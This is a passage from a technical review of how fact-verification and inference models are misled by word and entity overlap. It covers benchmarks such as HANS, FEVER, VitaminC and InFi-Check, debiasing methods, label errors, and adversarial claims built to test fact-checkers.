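BERT's 84% in the lexical category combines templates with very different results. BERT rejected 39% of the false inferences from sentences with "and", such as inferring "The actor saw the doctor" from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist". It rejected none of the plain swaps of subject and object, and none of the reversals based on a passive premise, such as the first example above.

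People don't make this mistake in the same one-sided way. Crowdworkers correctly labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97% accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Earlier tests had shown that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well. That task requires telling subjects from objects, so BERT could probably make that distinction but hadn't learned to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, increasing the training data by about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every category.

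That could mean that BERT had learned about roles, or that it had memorised the templates. To find out, they withheld some templates from the added data and tested on those. BERT rejected all the subject-object swaps without having trained on any, which is encouraging, but it did worse on passives. When they withheld the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. When they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, it got all of those wrong. It had apparently learned to associate passive premises with whichever label they had in training. On a separate set of comparative sentences with full overlap, the added data raised the share of false inferences rejected from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

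PAWS, by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), applied the same idea to paraphrase detection, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same. It contains about 108,000 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Many come from swapping words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier paraphrase data, which lacked such pairs, scored below 40% on PAWS. Adding PAWS examples to their training raised this to 85%.

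### Training against a known shortcut

Both tests date from 2019, but the result for BERT still holds. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a system that finds shortcuts in a dataset automatically. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, written as short programs. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label, then rewords examples to remove each pattern and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI it selected ten patterns, three of them versions of word overlap. One of these covers pairs that share more than half the words of the shorter sentence. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, 54% of such pairs were entailments.

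Ravuru and Srivastava then tried several ways of training a classifier to ignore these patterns. The most successful on HANS were forms of product of experts, a method that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used against dataset biases in 2019. It trains the main model jointly with a weak "bias" model that sees only the shortcut features. In its standard form, it multiplies their probabilities for each label *y*:

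p(y) = p_main(y) × p_bias(y) / Σ p_main(y′) × p_bias(y′)

The sum runs over all labels *y′*, and training minimises −log p(correct label). After training, the developer discards the bias model and uses only p_main.

A simplified case with two labels shows why this works. Suppose nine in ten full-overlap pairs are entailments, roughly as in MNLI. The bias model learns to give such pairs a 90% probability of entailment. If the main model gives them 50%, the product is also 90%. The training signal to the main model is proportional to the gap between the product and the correct answer, so each entailed pair pushes it towards entailment with a strength of 0.1, and each non-entailed pair pushes it away with a strength of 0.9. Over ten pairs the pushes cancel, since 9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9. Overlap alone then doesn't push the main model towards entailment, and it has to learn other features that separate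 the pairs. In ordinary training every push would have a strength of 0.5, so the nine pushes towards entailment would outweigh the one away from it.

The results below are the share of non-entailed HANS pairs that each model correctly rejected, averaged over three training runs. The weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and shortcut. The ± figures are standard deviations across those runs.

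| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 55.5% ± 18.5 | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, standard | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 90.2% ± 3.4 | 39.8% | 55.2% |

The standard BERT model scores 84.6% on MNLI, yet it accepts over 90% of the false inferences in the lexical category. Debiasing helps a lot on average and lowers the MNLI score by at most 1.2 points, but it is unreliable. Three runs with plain product of experts, differing only in random seed, rejected 37%, 51% and 75% of the lexical pairs.

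RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but more extensive pre-training, and without debiasing it does much better than the best debiased BERT. The choice of base model therefore seems to matter more for this error than the debiasing method. Standard RoBERTa still accepts about 70% of the false subsequence inferences, which attach a fact to the wrong entity.

### True claims in different words

A model that treats high word overlap as a sign of entailment may also treat low overlap as a sign against it. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, they found that inference models are strongly biased towards non-entailment when the sentences share few words, and that debiasing methods that work well on datasets like HANS mostly fail to correct this. A verifier with both biases could accept the Halden claim that reverses the roles and reject the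 one that is a true paraphrase.

HANS can't detect the reverse bias, a tendency to reject entailment when word overlap is low, because every hypothesis in it uses only words from the premise. Nearly all the debiased models in *UNMASK* still correctly label over 97% of HANS's entailed pairs, but that doesn't show whether they recognize true paraphrases that use different words.

In *UNMASK*'s rewording experiments, GPT-4o rewrote entailed pairs to reduce their word overlap while keeping the entailment, and a second language model checked the label. The classifiers' probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 points on average, depending on which version of overlap the edit removed. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since a human reviewer found that 5 of 50 edited inference pairs no longer clearly kept their label. The edits also often removed other cues.

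Ravuru and Srivastava are somewhat more hopeful than Rajaee about debiasing. Product of experts roughly halved the average shift in BERT's predictions after such edits. But this average covers nine cues, only three of which concern overlap, and it varied widely between runs.

### Adding a graph of the meaning

If the words mislead the classifier, it could be given the relation explicitly. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph of concepts joined by labelled links. In the graph for "Halden bought Norvik", a link labelled ARG0 connects "buy" to Halden, the buyer, and a link labelled ARG1 connects it to Norvik, the thing bought. A role reversal swaps the two labels, so the input contains the information needed to reject it.

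In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI using the text alone, AMR graphs written out as text, or both, and tested each version on HANS. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the HANS pairs, so the two error rates in the last columns follow approximately from the model's accuracy and the share of pairs it labelled as entailment.

| Input | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | HANS pairs accepted | False acceptance | False alarm |
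|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84% | 52% | 94.7% | 93% | 3% |
| AMR only | 74% | 51% | 98.3% | 97% | 1% |
| Text and AMR | 83% | 47% | 13.4% | 16% | 90% |

The overlap heuristic became slightly stronger when the model was given only graphs. Min, Yang and Wein suggest that the model matches the graph's nodes much as it matched words. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their nodes, and a model can count the shared nodes while ignoring the labels on the links. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

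Combining the text with the graph had the opposite effect. The model rejected almost everything, including 90% of the true inferences, and accepted false inferences slightly more often than true ones.

### Large language models

The same paper tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning by asking it whether each hypothesis follows from its premise. GPT-4o got 82% of HANS right from the text alone. Adding AMR to the prompt raised this to 87% but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%, because the model rejected many more true inferences.

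Min, Yang and Wein don't split GPT-4o's 82% accuracy on HANS by label, but their other figures give a range for how many false inferences it accepted from text alone. Adding AMR produced 1,759 more rejections, and the gain in accuracy implies that nearly all of the net change came from false inferences, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least about 10% of them without AMR. Given its overall accuracy, it can't have accepted more than about 36%. This is far below the 93% for their fine-tuned BERT, but accepting even one reversed or misattached claim in ten is a real weakness in a verifier.

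A large model fine-tuned on MNLI can have a much higher false acceptance rate. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MNLI rejected only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, which means they wrongly accepted 61% and 55%. Adding general guidance about the task as a training signal lowered these rates to 53% and 50%. It is hard to say how much of the problem MNLI caused without scores from before the fine-tuning, but these rates show that a classifier built from a large language model can still have it.

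In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test on 200 pairs, with premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" followed by either "The girl laughs" or "The dog laughs". Both hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa model got 65.5% right, where chance is 50%. They then generated a picture of each premise and had GPT-4o judge the hypothesis from the picture, which raised accuracy to 85%. Of the 30 errors, 25 came from faulty pictures. Using a score for the similarity between picture and hypothesis instead gave only 56% accuracy. GPT-4o was given only pictures of the premises, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have judged the written sentences.

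Word overlap also affects the internal representations of language models, which matters when developers use those representations to compute similarity scores. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. Models trained to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor changed an entity, but much less reliable when it changed only an attribute or a relation, for example by swapping subject and object. The test measured only similarity, and a model can still give the right verdict on a pair of sentences whose embeddings are close together.

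Generally, only small classifiers fine-tuned on data like MNLI seem to accept nearly all false claims that have high word overlap with the source. Prompted language models make this error much less often. There appears to be no published HANS score for a frontier model of 2026. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so current models probably do better on the short sentences in HANS, but finding the relevant relation in a long source is harder.

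The small classifiers still matter because they need so little compute that they can check every sentence a system generates, as they did in Sinha's detector. Developers should test the exact copy they plan to deploy on reversed claims and true paraphrases, because two training runs with nearly the same MNLI accuracy can differ by tens of points on the reversed claims.

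## Fact-checking datasets in which matching is enough

MNLI covers inference in general, so developers who want claims and evidence collected specifically for fact-checking usually train on FEVER. True claims in FEVER resemble their evidence more closely than false ones do, so a model can get many verdicts right without working out what relation the evidence states.

### How FEVER was made

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators took a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each stating a single fact. They could also use the opening sentences of linked pages, which made the claims less obvious. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, replacing an entity or relation with a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more general or more specific. Some of the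 altered claims are still true.

In the second stage, annotators searched Wikipedia introductions for evidence and labelled each claim supported, refuted or not enough information, without knowing which sentence the claim came from. Under the strict guidelines, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she could hold both citizenships.

This procedure largely explains why matching works. An unaltered claim is a simplified version of a real sentence and keeps many of its words and names. A substitution usually introduces a name that isn't in the sentence. None of the six alterations requires swapping the roles of two entities, so claims like "Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy" are probably rare.

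The resulting difference in word overlap is moderate. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports an average overlap between claim and evidence of 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims with not enough information.

### Stand-in evidence

The last of those figures must depend on a choice developers made after the annotation, because FEVER's "not enough information" claims come with no evidence. A classifier needs pairs of texts to train on, so developers have to supply a stand-in for the missing evidence. Thorne and colleagues tried both a random sentence from Wikipedia and a sentence from the page that their retriever ranked highest for the claim. The table gives the accuracy of their better classifier on the development set.

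| Stand-in sentence | Annotators' evidence supplied | Full system with retrieval | Full system, correct evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |
| From the top-ranked page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

Training with random sentences as the evidence for "not enough information" claims gives the better score when the annotators' evidence is supplied, but the worse one when the system has to find its own. Suppose the claim is "Halden Energy sued Norvik Wind" and the random sentence is about beetles. A model can get every such example right by learning to answer "not enough information" when the sentence is off topic, and "supported" or "refuted" when it is on topic. It doesn't have to learn to check whether an on-topic sentence mentions the claimed relation. But a retriever returns mostly on-topic sentences. Given one about Halden's purchase of Norvik, the model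 has learned to choose between "supported" and "refuted", when the correct label is "not enough information".

Thorne and colleagues found in their error analysis that the model trained on random sentences recognised fewer of the "not enough information" claims, because it classified related but uninformative evidence as supporting or refuting them. They don't report how many of these claims the model labelled as supported rather than refuted, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

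A sentence from the top-ranked page is a better stand-in, though it may still mention only one of the claim's entities. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) went further in CTKFacts, a set of 3,097 Czech claims based on news agency reports. They paired each "not enough information" claim with the paragraph its writer had derived it from. That paragraph is likely to name the same people and events, so a model has to check whether the claimed fact is there.

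### Guessing from the claim alone

Researchers often discuss overlap together with claim-only bias, another artifact of FEVER, in which the wording of a claim helps predict its label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

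The main cause was the phrasing of false claims. Annotators who had to falsify a sentence often negated it, and 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 88% of those containing "failed to" and 90% of those containing "yet to". World knowledge seems to have contributed less. A simpler model that started with random word vectors, which carry no world knowledge, still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% with pre-trained vectors.

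A model may accept the false claim "Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy" because the names match the source (overlap bias) or because the claim contains no suspicious phrase (claim-only bias). To tell these apart, a developer can replace the source with an unrelated text. If the model still accepts the claim, matching names can't be the reason.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues built a test set that makes the claim useless on its own. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a new claim and new evidence with the same label but a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs gives the opposite label. In their example, the first claim and the first piece of evidence come from FEVER:

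| | Evidence: he belonged to a gang with roots in Los Angeles | Evidence: he was born in Havana and never left the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Stanley Williams spent his whole life in Cuba | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim: he moved from Cuba to California at 15 | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears in one supported pair and one refuted pair, as does each piece of evidence. A model that sees only the claim or only the evidence can therefore do no better than 50%. The example also shows that a claim can be labelled as supported when the evidence doesn't fully support it, since belonging to a Los Angeles gang doesn't show that anyone moved there at 15. Still, two people who checked 285 of the 956 pairs agreed with 94% of the labels.

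Models trained on FEVER were much less accurate on the new pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3%, and that of NSMN, the leading system in the first FEVER competition, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Giving more weight to training claims that contained a give-away phrase but had an unexpected label raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs to only 61.6%.

This symmetric test set doesn't remove overlap bias, because it balances claims and evidence separately and not the match between them. If supporting evidence usually shares more words with the claim than refuting evidence does, a model that counts shared words can still score well above 50%.

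### When the match itself predicts the label

Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021) present evidence of an entity-based artifact in FEVER in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*. They linked the entities in FEVER's development claims to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For claims with at least two entities, they checked whether the graph contained a direct relation between any two of them.

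| Direct relation in Wikidata | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 998 | 571 | 64% |
| No | 1,404 | 1,928 | 42% |

A direct relation in Wikidata between a claim's entities is about 1.8 times as common among supported claims as among refuted ones. This likelihood ratio makes the relation a useful cue but far from a decisive one, and 58% of the supported claims have no such relation.

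Dong and colleagues did not count how many of a claim's entities appear in its evidence, so the connection to entity overlap is indirect. But a passage about one entity will rarely mention an unrelated one. FEVER includes the false claim that the fictional character Stan Beeman appears only in BBC shows, and the evidence against it is that he is in a US television series. That evidence doesn't mention the BBC, so the claim's entity overlap is 1/2. A model trained on many such examples can learn to reject claims with an unmatched name, but it gets little training in rejecting false claims in which every name matches.

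Unrelated entities also mislead retrievers. For the claim that the actor Johnny Galecki appeared only in NBC shows, a BERT-based retriever returned five sentences, four of them about *The Tonight Show* or other NBC programmes. Dong and colleagues also made false claims by replacing the second entity in true ones. The retriever found the evidence for 69% of these claims, compared with 92% of the originals. Some false claims may therefore reach the verifier without the sentence that refutes them.

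An overlap-only baseline shows how well a model could do by matching words, which average overlap doesn't, because it predicts the label from word overlap alone. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) use one in *SEA-NLI* to check an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentence pairs and native speakers reviewed them. The baseline labels the hypotheses with the highest word overlap as entailments, those in the middle as contradictions and those with the lowest as neutral.

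Chomphooyod and colleagues removed easy examples by discarding any that a simple word-based classifier or a strong inference model got right. The "normal" set contains pairs that passed this filter at the first attempt, and the "hard" set contains pairs that GPT-5.2 had to rewrite under tighter constraints. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the baseline and for a similar rule that uses only the length of the hypothesis. Random guessing would score roughly 33.

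| Set | Overlap only | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Normal | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| Hard | 39.7 | 54.0 |

Filtering alone barely made overlap less useful as a cue, even though the instructions to GPT-5.2 already forbade high overlap in entailed pairs. Rewriting made it much less useful, but length became a better cue in the hard set than it had been before filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the hard set's larger share of entailments. Dataset makers evidently need to test for several cues at once.

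These scores are based on words rather than entities. An equivalent check for entities would accept a claim whenever all its names appear in the source. This check would take little compute, and its two error rates would show how much of a verifier's score on a dataset could come from name matching.

### Datasets that break the link

VitaminC keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia edits that altered a fact, then had annotators write claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. In one edit, worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family went from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that the Prius had sold more than 5 million and the new one supports it, although both name the same car and company.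 Annotators were also told to avoid copying phrases from the evidence where possible, so that supported claims wouldn't have much higher word overlap with it than refuted ones.

A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict between the two versions in only 56% of cases. When it fails to switch between "supported" and "refuted", one of the two verdicts must be wrong, though the error may be a false acceptance or a false alarm. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the share to 86%.

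That is a large improvement, but much of it may come from closer attention to numbers. About 47% of VitaminC's real edits change a number, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). A third of the dataset's 488,904 pairs come from edits that annotators invented from FEVER claims. A model could do well on VitaminC and still confuse a buyer with a seller.

FAVIQ (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing relations. Its roughly 188,000 claims derive from ambiguous questions that people asked while looking for information. Someone who asks what year a film is from, for example, may mean the year it was shot or the year it was released. For a film shot in 2017 and released in 2019, FAVIQ's method can produce the false claim that it came out in 2017. An article about the film may well contain both years, so a model has to check which event each year refers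 to.

Atanasova and colleagues built SufficientFacts to test whether models can detect when evidence is no longer enough to settle a claim. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer (whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles). They then took examples that all three models had classified correctly and deleted a sentence or phrase from the evidence.

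In one FEVER example, the claim is that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The shortened evidence gives only a release date, but BERT still labeled the claim "supported".

Atanasova and colleagues selected 1,000 cases in which all three models still considered the evidence sufficient after part of it was deleted. Human annotators disagreed with the models in 430 of them (43%). This is not a false acceptance rate, because the sample contains only cases on which the models agreed, and some of the verdicts were "refuted". The share was highest, at 78%, for deletions of a whole sentence from HoVer's evidence, which often break a chain of facts. For deletions of only a phrase, it was about a quarter on all three datasets.

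Claim-only bias explains little of this for FEVER and VitaminC. Given those claims without evidence, the models returned a verdict other than "not enough information" in fewer than 4% of cases. (For HoVer, BERT did so in 36%.) So in most of the FEVER cases, something in the remaining evidence must have prompted the verdict. It need not have been a full match of entities, since the *Unison* evidence never mentions Atlantic Records, an omission that a simple entity check would have caught.

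A further experiment seems to count against overlap bias. Atanasova and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with that of another claim, choosing the one that shared the most words with the original claim. Before any extra training, the three models correctly found the evidence insufficient in 70% to 98% of cases, whereas a model that relied only on shared words should have done badly.

These results rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that models accept any text that shares enough words with the claim. They are weaker evidence that models check relations, because evidence written for another claim often concerns a different subject, and a model can reject it without checking what it says about the original subject. The highest scores, around 97%, are for HoVer, which merges "refuted" with "not enough information", making the right answer easier to reach. On FEVER, the models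 were still wrong in 15% to 18% of cases.

Atanasova and colleagues also improved the training data without further annotation. They added examples with shortened evidence, which they labelled insufficient when the two other models both classified it that way. As further examples of insufficient evidence, they used the single sentence from the same document that shared the most words with the claim. These examples train a model to recognise that a sentence on the right topic can still be useless, rather than just to spot a change of topic, as FEVER's random stand-ins do. BERT's F1 score on the FEVER part of SufficientFacts rose from 59.5 to 67.2, with a small gain on FEVER itself.

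### What a newer benchmark rewards

Most of this work used small classifiers and claims written by annotators. LLM-AggreFact, a more recent benchmark, combines existing datasets and consists largely of statements that language models generated from a source. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined what it takes to label its examples correctly in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* They had GPT-4o-mini reason step by step through 30,400 claims, each with its source document, and kept the 24,100 traces that ended in the correct label. After reading 1,000 of these, they sorted the reasoning into six patterns.

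The most common pattern by far was direct matching, where the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim. In one example, the document contained the claim word for word. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer, although one dataset of news summaries required it about half the time. The paper's chart shows 27,988 instances of direct matching in 24,100 traces, so the exact percentage of traces that used it isn't available.

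A verifier can correctly accept the claim "Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind" by matching it directly to the same sentence in the evidence. A verifier that only matches names would accept the claim too, so a test made up mainly of such examples can't distinguish the two verifiers.

Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a verifier with 1 billion parameters on the traces and classified its mistakes. The most common was what they call lexical overlap bias, in which the verifier accepts a claim because its wording resembles the document. This affected 5.3% of all examples, supported and unsupported together, slightly more than failures to combine information (4.6%). If half the claims were unsupported, this bias alone would have led the verifier to accept at least 10.6% of the unsupported ones.

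The evidence has several weaknesses. All the traces come from one model, and another might reason differently. The filter removed the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, so if that model tends to miss wrong relations, the filter removed the examples where it missed them. Results from a compressed 1-billion-parameter verifier are weak evidence about larger ones. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the cause of each error by reading the output. They didn't reword claims to see whether the verdict changed, so some errors under "lexical overlap" may have had other causes.

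### Wrong labels

Some apparent false acceptances are errors in the dataset. If a claim labelled unsupported is in fact supported, a verifier that accepts it is right but gets marked wrong. Let *e* be the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. If these label errors are unrelated to the verifier's own errors, then:

measured false acceptance rate = (1 − e) × true false acceptance rate + e × (1 − false alarm rate)

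If *e* is 8% and the verifier's true error rates are both 5%, the measured false acceptance rate is 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 95%, or about 12%. As the verifier improves, bad labels account for a larger share of its measured false acceptances.

The 8% is realistic for at least one collection. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, with supported and unsupported claims in equal numbers. They ran four language models on the examples and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label but three automated judges approved its reasoning. Human annotators inspected the 344 cases that remained and found 117 wrong labels, 159 debatable claims and 68 model errors.

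After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable claims, supported examples rose from 872 to 897 and unsupported ones fell from 869 to 693. So at least a fifth of the original "unsupported" labels were wrong or debatable, compared with at most 11% of the "supported" ones. At least 70 or so of the 117 corrections must have changed a label from unsupported to supported, which is about 8% of the original unsupported labels.

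In one debatable case, a verifier accepted a claim because it recognized "Red Devils" as a nickname for Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have called the claim unsupported. Cases like this look like careless matching even though the verifier identified the entity correctly.

Cleaning the data also dropped MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for fact-checking, from second to fifth among nine verifiers, behind OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models that it had previously beaten.

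Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure of 16% wrong or debatable labels to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first. Rates do vary, and Thorne and colleagues found only four wrong labels when they checked 227 FEVER claims themselves. Seo and colleagues' method may also favour the models, because the annotators judged a model's written reasoning, which could have persuaded them, and saw only cases in which a model disagreed with the label. They would therefore have missed any false claim that the label and all four models treated as true.

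## Test claims that keep the entities and change the relation

FEVER probably contains few claims that put the right names in the wrong relation, so researchers testing verifiers on this error have to construct them. They usually alter a true claim so that the source no longer supports it, using only names that the source contains. The original and altered claims form a minimal pair, nearly identical but with different correct verdicts. A verifier that only checks whether a claim's entities occur in the source will accept both, so it gets exactly half of such a test right.

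### From name swaps to rewritten summaries

The table applies five operations to the Halden article, which continues: "Brandt Capital had owned Norvik Wind since 2011. After the sale it closed its Oslo office." The last two columns show which operations appear in two collections of constructed errors, FactCC and InFi-Check.

| Operation | True claim | Altered claim | FactCC | InFi-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
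| Swap in another entity from the source | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind in 2019 | Brandt Capital bought Norvik Wind in 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse the roles | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind in 2019 | Norvik Wind bought Halden Energy in 2019 | No | Not separately |
| Replace the predicate | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind in 2019 | Halden Energy founded Norvik Wind in 2019 | Only by negation | Yes |
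| Merge two sentences onto one subject | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind. Brandt Capital closed its Oslo office. | Halden Energy bought Norvik Wind and closed its Oslo office | No | Yes |
| Reverse a link between events | Brandt Capital closed its Oslo office after selling Norvik Wind | Brandt Capital sold Norvik Wind after closing its Oslo office | No | Yes |

Every altered claim has an entity overlap of 100%. Tests can also reverse cause and effect. For example, if an article says a sale led to a closure, the altered claim is that the closure led to the sale. Other tests combine details that are each possible but can't all be true together, or change the page a claim cites. Some also include reordered true claims to catch verifiers that reject any change of order.

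FactCC is a verifier for machine-written summaries. To train it, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, took random sentences from news articles and altered them by rule. One rule replaced a name with another name from the same article. Others swapped numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". The supported examples were the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back.

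FactCC, a BERT model fine-tuned on these examples, was tested on 503 sentences from real summarisation systems. Its accuracy on consistent sentences and its accuracy on inconsistent ones averaged 74%. BERT models trained on MNLI or FEVER each averaged 52%, little better than guessing.

The rules are crude, though. The entity rule can replace a person's name with any other name, so one example changes "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a model could reject without reading the article. It also changes only one name at a time, so it can't reverse two roles. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) argues that rules can hardly simulate every kind of error, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that FactCC fails on summaries whose wording differs a lot from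 the article's.

FactCC has no rule for errors that merge facts about two people, though Kryściński and colleagues print a real error of this kind. The article was about a woman who faced charges after her quadriplegic son was left in the woods. The summariser gave the son his mother's name and age and wrote that he could not be extradited.

In *InFi-Check* (2026), Bai, Si and colleagues used language models instead of rules. One model summarises a news or encyclopedia article in 100 to 200 words, and others check each sentence against the article and rewrite any that the article doesn't support. A model then makes one of nine specified kinds of change and explains it. Besides those in the table, these include turning a prediction into a fact, shortening a phrase until its meaning changes, and adding an unsupported detail. Another kind swaps circumstances, as when "10 students and 2 teachers"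 becomes "2 students and 10 teachers", which keeps every word and number.

The test set has 519 summaries, 252 of them unaltered. GPT-4.1 filtered out faulty examples. Three annotators then checked 140 of the remaining examples and found two problems, both in summaries that should have been error-free.

### Which errors verifiers miss

Bai and colleagues' main results count an error as detected only if the model names the right kind, which is harder than rejecting the summary. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, correctly labelled only 10 of 64 coreference errors, but it labelled another 38 as entity errors and so still flagged those summaries as wrong. False acceptance is measured by how many altered summaries a model called error-free, which can be calculated from the paper's confusion matrices. InFi-Checker, in the last column, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Bai and colleagues trained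 on 15,660 examples made in the same way. The other models' prompts included one worked example.

| Kind of error | Altered summaries | Accepted by GPT-4o | By DeepSeek V3.2 | By o3 | By InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Entity | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Circumstance | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coreference (merged sentences, swapped pronouns) | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
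| Link between events | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported addition | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Unaltered summaries wrongly rejected* | 252 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 30 |

The three general models accepted 1% to 6% of the predicate errors and 14% to 24% of the entity errors, so these results don't suggest that wrong predicates are harder to detect than wrong entities. The range for entity errors is very rough because there were only 21 of them, and some were mild, such as shortening "In France and Italy" to "In France". Reversed links between events were by far the hardest errors to detect, with 37% to 60% accepted. A few outputs have no recorded label, so the true acceptance rates could be slightly higher.

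Role reversals are the main gap in these tests. The closest operation is the swap of circumstances, which the models nearly always caught, but that category also includes changed dates. HANS is still the best evidence on reversals, but its sentences are short. It is unclear whether current models find reversals harder to detect than entity swaps when the source is long.

### Attacks on fact-checking systems

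A second line of work collects claims designed to fool fact-checking systems. In the FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019, some teams built the systems and others wrote the claims. The resulting dataset has 1,174 claims, 1,000 of them from the organisers. The contest used the FEVER score, which credits a correct verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the system also retrieves a complete set of evidence. A low score can therefore result from wrong verdicts or from failure to retrieve the evidence.

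Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, review 53 attacks, of which 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence and 2 change both. None is designed specifically to reverse roles, and many of the others concern different failures:

- Some break retrieval. One replaces "Harvard University" with "university", for example, so that the search has no name to match.
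- Some cause false alarms. An attack that requires reasoning about subsets led to over 80% wrong verdicts on average, but its claims are true and the intended error is "not enough information".
- Some plant fabricated evidence. If a planted page says that Norvik bought Halden, that page does support the claim, and the mistake lies in trusting it.

Retrieval failures and wrong verdicts aren't always easy to separate. Liu and colleagues classify rewriting claims in a conversational style as an attack on retrieval, and it cut one retriever's recall of the right pages from 90% to 72%. With that retriever, the accuracy of a BERT-based verifier fell by 14 points. But it also fell by 12 points when the verifier received the correct evidence, so retrieval can't explain most of the loss.

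The most relevant attack is a set of 103 rules that Thorne wrote for common sentence patterns in FEVER. The rules reword a claim, negate it, or both, and mostly keep its names. For example, "X was directed by Y" might become "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". With the correct evidence supplied, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87% on the original claims to 67% on the altered ones, and BERT's fell from 85% to 62%.

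Two systems from the first FEVER competition failed in different ways on the altered claims. UKP-Athene still found nearly as much of the evidence as it had for the original claims, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 38%, and it labelled most of the altered claims "supported". Papelo's recall of evidence dropped from 63% to 42%, and it mostly answered "not enough information". Only UKP-Athene's pattern suggests false acceptance, and Thorne's figures don't give a rate for it because the altered set also contains true claims.

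FEVER has at least one good example of a claim with the right names in the wrong relation. The claim is that Philip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*, but according to the evidence, Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it. Thorne uses this claim to illustrate rewording, and the contest does not score claims of this kind separately.

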